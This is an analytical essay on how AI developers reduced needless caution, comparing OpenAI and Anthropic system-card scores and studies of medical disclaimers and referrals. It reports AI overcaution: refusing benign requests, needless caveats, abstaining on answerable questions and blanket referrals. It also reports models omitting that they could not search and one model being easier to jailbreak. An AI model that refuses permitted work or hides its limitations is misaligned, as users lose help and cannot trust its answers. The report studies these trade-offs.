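In March 2026, OpenAI trained needless caution out of ChatGPT's most-used model, and it has since published safety scores for that model and its successors. These scores can't isolate the effect of removing caveats, because each release changes many other things. But they cover a real product, and some measure hedging, emergency advice and conversations about self-harm, which most tests for false refusals leave out.

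### GPT‑5.3 Instant

OpenAI released GPT‑5.3 Instant after users complained that GPT‑5.2 Instant refused safe questions and sounded preachy. In OpenAI's archery example, the new model skips the warnings and asks for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and the distance. In another example, the replies differ less than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI praises the new model for no longer telling a lonely user in San Francisco that they are not broken, but the new reply still gives that reassurance in other words. Its first sentence says that trouble with dating there is not usually a sign that something is wrong with the person, and near the end it calls the trouble "Not a personal failure."

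The new model was also more accurate than earlier models. With web search, its hallucination rate was 26.8% lower on questions about medicine, law and finance, and 22.5% lower on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Without web search, the reductions were 19.7% and 9.6%. Because the model made fewer errors, some of the caveats it dropped may no longer have been warranted.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported scores for GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult prompts modeled on real conversations. Each score is the share of answers containing nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave new scores for both models on revised tests. The table shows the change from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant in each card.

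| Category | Tested in March | Tested in May |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926 → 0.866 | 0.940 → 0.857 |
| Self-harm | 0.923 → 0.895 | 0.936 → 0.884 |
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.965 → 0.926 | 0.959 → 0.925 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.832 → 0.921 | 0.947 → 0.927 |
| Graphic violence (later called gore) | 0.852 → 0.781 | 0.766 → 0.867 |
| Hate | 0.851 → 0.868 | 0.852 → 0.904 |
| Extremism | 0.979 → 0.981 | 0.981 → 1.000 |

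In March, unsafe answers about sexual content rose from 7.4% to 13.4%, and unsafe answers about self-harm rose from 7.7% to 10.5%. Both increases appeared again in May, so they are probably real. Safety on violent illicit behavior also fell both times, although OpenAI said the March drop had low statistical significance. The largest change in March was an improvement in safety on nonviolent illicit behavior, but May showed a small decline. Safety on graphic violence fell in March and improved in May.

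Some of these scores rose both times, whereas all of them should have fallen if the release had only raised the model's threshold for refusing. Warranted caution seems to have weakened in two or three areas, while other changes offset or outweighed any loss elsewhere.

OpenAI's summary of the March results is slightly generous to GPT‑5.3. OpenAI ranks it above GPT‑5.1 Instant on average, but GPT‑5.3's unweighted average across the eight categories in that card (the seven above and biology, where every model scored 1.000) is 0.905, compared with 0.909 for GPT‑5.1. OpenAI's ranking holds if the average also includes its three tests with simulated users, in which GPT‑5.1 did much worse on mental health.

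Before launch, OpenAI also tried the model on live traffic and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. This result is reassuring about ordinary use but less so about difficult conversations, which are rare enough that a live trial could miss a change of a few percentage points. For sexual content, OpenAI relies partly on safeguards outside the model.

### Better hedging, worse triage

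The March card also covers HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own grading rubric. The overall score hardly moved, from 55.4% to 54.1%, and the answers were about the same length. The average hid larger changes on a set of criteria that physicians had agreed on:

| Behavior | Change from GPT‑5.2 Instant, in points |
|---|---|
| Asking for important missing information | +4.4 |
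| Hedging where the uncertainty can't be resolved | +4.0 |
| Handling emergencies | −10.1 |
| Accuracy when local health care matters but is unclear | −5.5 |

The result on hedging is the most direct evidence about honest uncertainty from any of these releases. OpenAI had trained the model to leave out needless caveats, and it became better at hedging where no further information could settle the question. This would be expected if the model had learned to tell warranted caveats from needless ones, but confirming that would also require knowing how often it hedged on questions with a clear answer. The card lists only changes larger than two points and doesn't give that figure.

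The loss on emergencies matters more to users. A model can ask someone with a mild rash a few questions first, but it should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before anything else. OpenAI says the problem was mainly about when to ask for more context before referring the person to care, but doesn't say whether the model asked too much or too little. The model had become better at asking for missing information, so it may have started asking in emergencies too, though this is a guess. The HealthBench results in OpenAI's later cards don't include this breakdown, so they don't show whether emergency advice recovered.

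### From GPT‑5.5 Instant to GPT‑5.6

GPT‑5.5 Instant followed in May. OpenAI found it significantly worse than GPT‑5.3 Instant in two categories: scores fell from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. The gore policy covers gratuitously graphic descriptions, not help with violence, so that drop is less alarming than it sounds. The new model was also easier to jailbreak, though OpenAI calls that test directional, not definitive.

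OpenAI updated the model in May and June, then replaced it in August with GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August models, retested the series as far back as GPT‑5.3 Instant. The tests used the models' lowest reasoning settings, as most ChatGPT conversations do.

| Test | GPT‑5.3 Instant | GPT‑5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑5.6 Luna |
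|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Illicit behavior (nonviolent) | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |

The two updates raised the model's scores considerably. By June it scored higher than GPT‑5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories of disallowed content, equal in one and lower in one. The card doesn't include GPT‑5.2 Instant, so it can't show whether the series had returned to the level it had before OpenAI reduced its caution. It also doesn't show how the updates raised the scores. OpenAI may have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or made it refuse more often, including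 when it shouldn't.

GPT‑5.6 Sol soon reversed part of the gain, doing significantly worse than the June update on sexual content, gore and simulated conversations about self-harm. In these conversations, another model plays a distressed user and reacts to each reply, which can reveal failures that a single question would not. As in March, OpenAI saw no matching increase in failures in live traffic and said it would investigate the difference.

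Shorter answers to health questions initially scored lower. When OpenAI reran HealthBench in May, GPT‑5.3 Instant's answers were a fifth shorter than GPT‑5.2 Instant's and scored 3.6 points lower. The difference fell to 1.0 point with an adjustment for length, which OpenAI had introduced because long answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric. GPT‑5.6 Sol then wrote shorter answers than GPT‑5.5 Instant (1,514 characters on average, down from 1,922) and scored higher, even without the adjustment. It also made about 60% fewer errors on OpenAI's three sets of factual prompts. A developer can therefore make answers shorter without making them worse, at least when the model itself improves.

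### Why the releases are not an experiment

The losses of March 2026 may not be due to reduced caution. GPT‑5.3 Instant also had a new tone, used web results differently and made fewer factual errors, and any of these changes could have affected its answers about self-harm. Isolating the effect of reduced caution would require comparing two versions of the model that differed only in whether training had discouraged refusals and caveats. OpenAI ran that kind of comparison for safe-completions but has published none for this model.

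Only scores from the same card are comparable, and OpenAI warns against comparing across cards. The tests change between cards. Between March and May, OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment, and GPT‑5.1 Instant's score on nonviolent illicit behavior rose from 0.656 to 0.907. OpenAI also compares each new model with the latest versions of the older ones, which may differ from the versions it first released. GPT‑5.3 Instant's HealthBench answers averaged 2,140 characters in March but 1,724 in May. OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores of a later model, GPT‑6 Astra, 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test.

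The choice of prompts may also make new models look better than they are. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. An older model will do poorly on prompts chosen for its own failures, and its successor can score higher simply because it fails on different prompts. This would tend to hide a loss of caution in the newer model.

The most serious gap is the lack of a published rate of unnecessary refusals. OpenAI announced that GPT‑5.3 Instant "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals", but neither the announcement nor the system card gives a rate. The tables above don't measure it, since a model that refused everything would have scored 1.000 in every category. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can calculate how much needless caution OpenAI removed for each unsafe answer it added.

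### Later releases with both error rates

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT‑5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is also less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats.

The same card gives both error rates for biology. The last column applies the earlier formula for $d'$ to the dual-use requests, counting every safe response as a refusal.

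| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Benign requests refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 8.3% | 2.8 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 1.1% | 3.6 |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% | 3.9 |
| GPT‑6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 3.6% | 3.9 |

In the first two rows, the model's false refusals fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, and its safe handling of dangerous requests fell by 1.5 percentage points. If only the threshold for refusing had moved, the share handled safely would have dropped to about 79% for severe requests and 71% for dual-use ones. So most of the change came from the model getting better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, though it also lost a little warranted caution.

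The later GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6 Sol were much safer on biology than GPT‑5.6 Sol, but they refused benign biology requests more often. Astra's overall improvement on harmless requests therefore did not extend to biology. These comparisons are no better controlled than those for the Instant models, but they cover both unsafe answers and needless refusals.

OpenAI also now uses different refusal thresholds for different users. It trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If the flags are accurate, this could reduce the harm from answering everyone else more freely. A researcher flagged by mistake would get more false refusals than before.

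### Claude models in both directions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which the company released on June 30, reports both kinds of error for many of its tests. One test, of the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has 61 requests that the model should refuse, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive ones that it should carry out, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times. For the $d'$ given here, any permitted request that the model did not complete counts as a refusal.

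| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 2.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% | 3.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 3.3 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious than Sonnet 4.6, almost entirely because its threshold shifted. It refused far more malicious requests but failed on about three times as many permitted ones, and its $d'$ barely changed.

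The two Mythos models differ in the opposite direction. Mythos 5 failed on 0.4% of permitted requests, compared with 10.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. If the only change had been a higher threshold for refusing, refusals of malicious requests would have fallen from 96% to about 63%, but they fell only to 90%. Even so, the share of malicious requests not refused more than doubled, from 3.8% to 9.8%. With only 61 requests of each kind, a few of them could account for much of the difference.

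A broader test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on both harmful and benign requests. Harmless responses to harmful requests fell from 97.7% to 96.7%, mainly because advice on using illegal drugs more safely sometimes included specific doses. Refusals of benign requests rose from 0.40% to 0.59%, mostly on questions about explosives, including safety procedures and regulations. A single overall measure of caution would not have shown that the model had become too free with advice about drugs and too careful about explosives. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website, Sonnet 5 gave harmless responses to 99.2% of harmful requests and refused 1.5% of benign ones.

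Sonnet 5 also abstains more than Sonnet 4.6. On AA‑Omniscience, a test of factual recall without web search, Sonnet 5 declined to answer 26.6% of questions, more than any other model in the comparison. Sonnet 4.6 declined about 16% (calculated from Anthropic's figures). Wrong answers fell from 35.0% to 26.5%, and right answers fell by only about two percentage points, so roughly a fifth of the added abstentions replaced a right answer.

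On another test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, Sonnet 5's added abstentions were mostly needless. The test gives the model a short passage and asks which of two people it describes. When the passage contained the answer, Sonnet 5 was right 72.4% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 88.1%. Nearly all of the difference came from Sonnet 5 answering "cannot be determined". Anthropic had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy and thinks this may partly explain the results on factual recall.

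Sonnet 5 flatters users less than its predecessor, but Anthropic also rated it slightly worse on "wet blanket", a measure of discouraging, dismissive or moralizing replies. Anthropic suggests the two changes may be linked. Similarly, when Kumar and colleagues trained a model on human advice, the training increased both warranted and unwarranted pushback.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted disclaimers, which refusal rates don't measure. The researchers collected 500 medical questions that people often search for online, on subjects ranging from drug interactions to mental health. In early 2025, they asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times.

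| Year of model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is large, but it looks steady partly because of which models the researchers tested. The figure for 2022 comes from one model, GPT‑3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash attached a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. If the nine models from that year are weighted equally, the other eight averaged about 1%. Most developers' disclaimers had therefore nearly disappeared by 2024, a year earlier than it appears from the table.

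Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only explicit statements, such as "I am an AI", that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor, so an answer that told a user to go to an emergency room at once would have counted as having no disclaimer.

The disclaimers that disappeared from newer models had not been well placed. GPT‑3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but to 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. For most medical questions, then, the loss of disclaimers removed little that could have helped a reader decide which answers to check.

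Disclaimers on medical images were more informative, so losing them would harm users more. The researchers also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X‑rays and photographs of skin. The models added disclaimers significantly more often when the image showed something serious. GPT‑4 Turbo, for example, added one to 34% of all mammograms and 52% of the most suspicious ones. The paper reports that the share of images given a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match its own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and the average for the four models from 2025 works out at about 10%.

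Models that diagnosed the images more accurately included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues see this as a potential danger, because an accurate model is still no substitute for a doctor. It could also mean that developers dropped disclaimers as they became less necessary. We can't tell from the data, because newer models were both more accurate and trained differently. The researchers say they can't identify the design changes behind the decline in disclaimers, so training against over-caution is only one possible cause.

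### Whether referrals track urgency

A study that counted referrals had very different results. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) describes a test of GPT‑4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek‑V3 on 227 real messages from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. A doctor and a psychologist sorted the messages into three levels of urgency. GPT‑4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 by the strongest caution in it, where 1 meant no caution, 2 a general disclaimer, 4 advice to see a doctor and 5 advice to see one urgently.

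Of the 908 answers, 97% told the patient to consult a professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers to medical questions, but in this test 89% of its answers told the patient to see a doctor, urgently or not. The questions differed, and undiagnosed symptoms call for a doctor more often than a question about a drug does. Still, a model can evidently stop including the disclaimer that it is not a doctor and continue to refer patients to one.

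All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent messages. Only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages lacked a clear referral, so warranted caution was mostly intact. The models were also often overcautious. The study defined the 77 least urgent messages as those for which online advice was enough at first, yet its published counts imply that at least 57% of the answers to them included advice to see a doctor. About 5% included advice to go urgently. Urgent referrals were therefore more informative about a patient's own case than the general advice to see a doctor, which was close to a blanket caveat.

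The ratings are approximate, because GPT‑4o agreed only moderately with human doctors about some models' answers and was also rating its own. Reis did not check whether the medical advice was correct. The test took place in July 2025, before the GPT‑5 series, so the study can't show whether referrals continued after OpenAI later tried to remove caveats. Emergency handling got worse with GPT‑5.3 Instant, which is a reason to repeat the study.

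### Do disclaimers protect users?

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer from a chatbot to carry a disclaimer. They argue that chatbots write fluently and sound authoritative, so users may mistake their answers for advice a clinician has approved, then delay treatment or treat themselves incorrectly. Reis considers a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard, and cites an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

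But Reis also cites research suggesting that disclaimers alone hardly change what users think or do. Users can easily stop reading a notice that appears under every answer. A disclaimer can also protect the company from liability without making the patient any safer. Needless referrals can send people with minor complaints to crowded clinics. According to a survey that Reis cites, people without regular access to primary care are especially likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. Telling them to "see your doctor" may be of little use.

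Much of this disagreement is about blanket disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues also want disclaimers to adapt to the severity of the case and the likelihood of a misunderstanding. Such selective warnings may work better, since the readers Zhou and colleagues tested usually looked up an answer that began with an expression of doubt.

Some disclaimers are warranted because the model failed to do something the user expects. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. With the most reasoning allowed, GPT‑5.6 Sol failed to mention that it couldn't search in 77.8% of its final answers, and GPT‑6 Astra in 1.6%. (OpenAI ran the test without the instructions it uses in its own products to prevent such omissions.) OpenAI also describes Astra as less prone to excessive caveats, so a model can become much more open about a specific limitation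 while adding fewer needless warnings.
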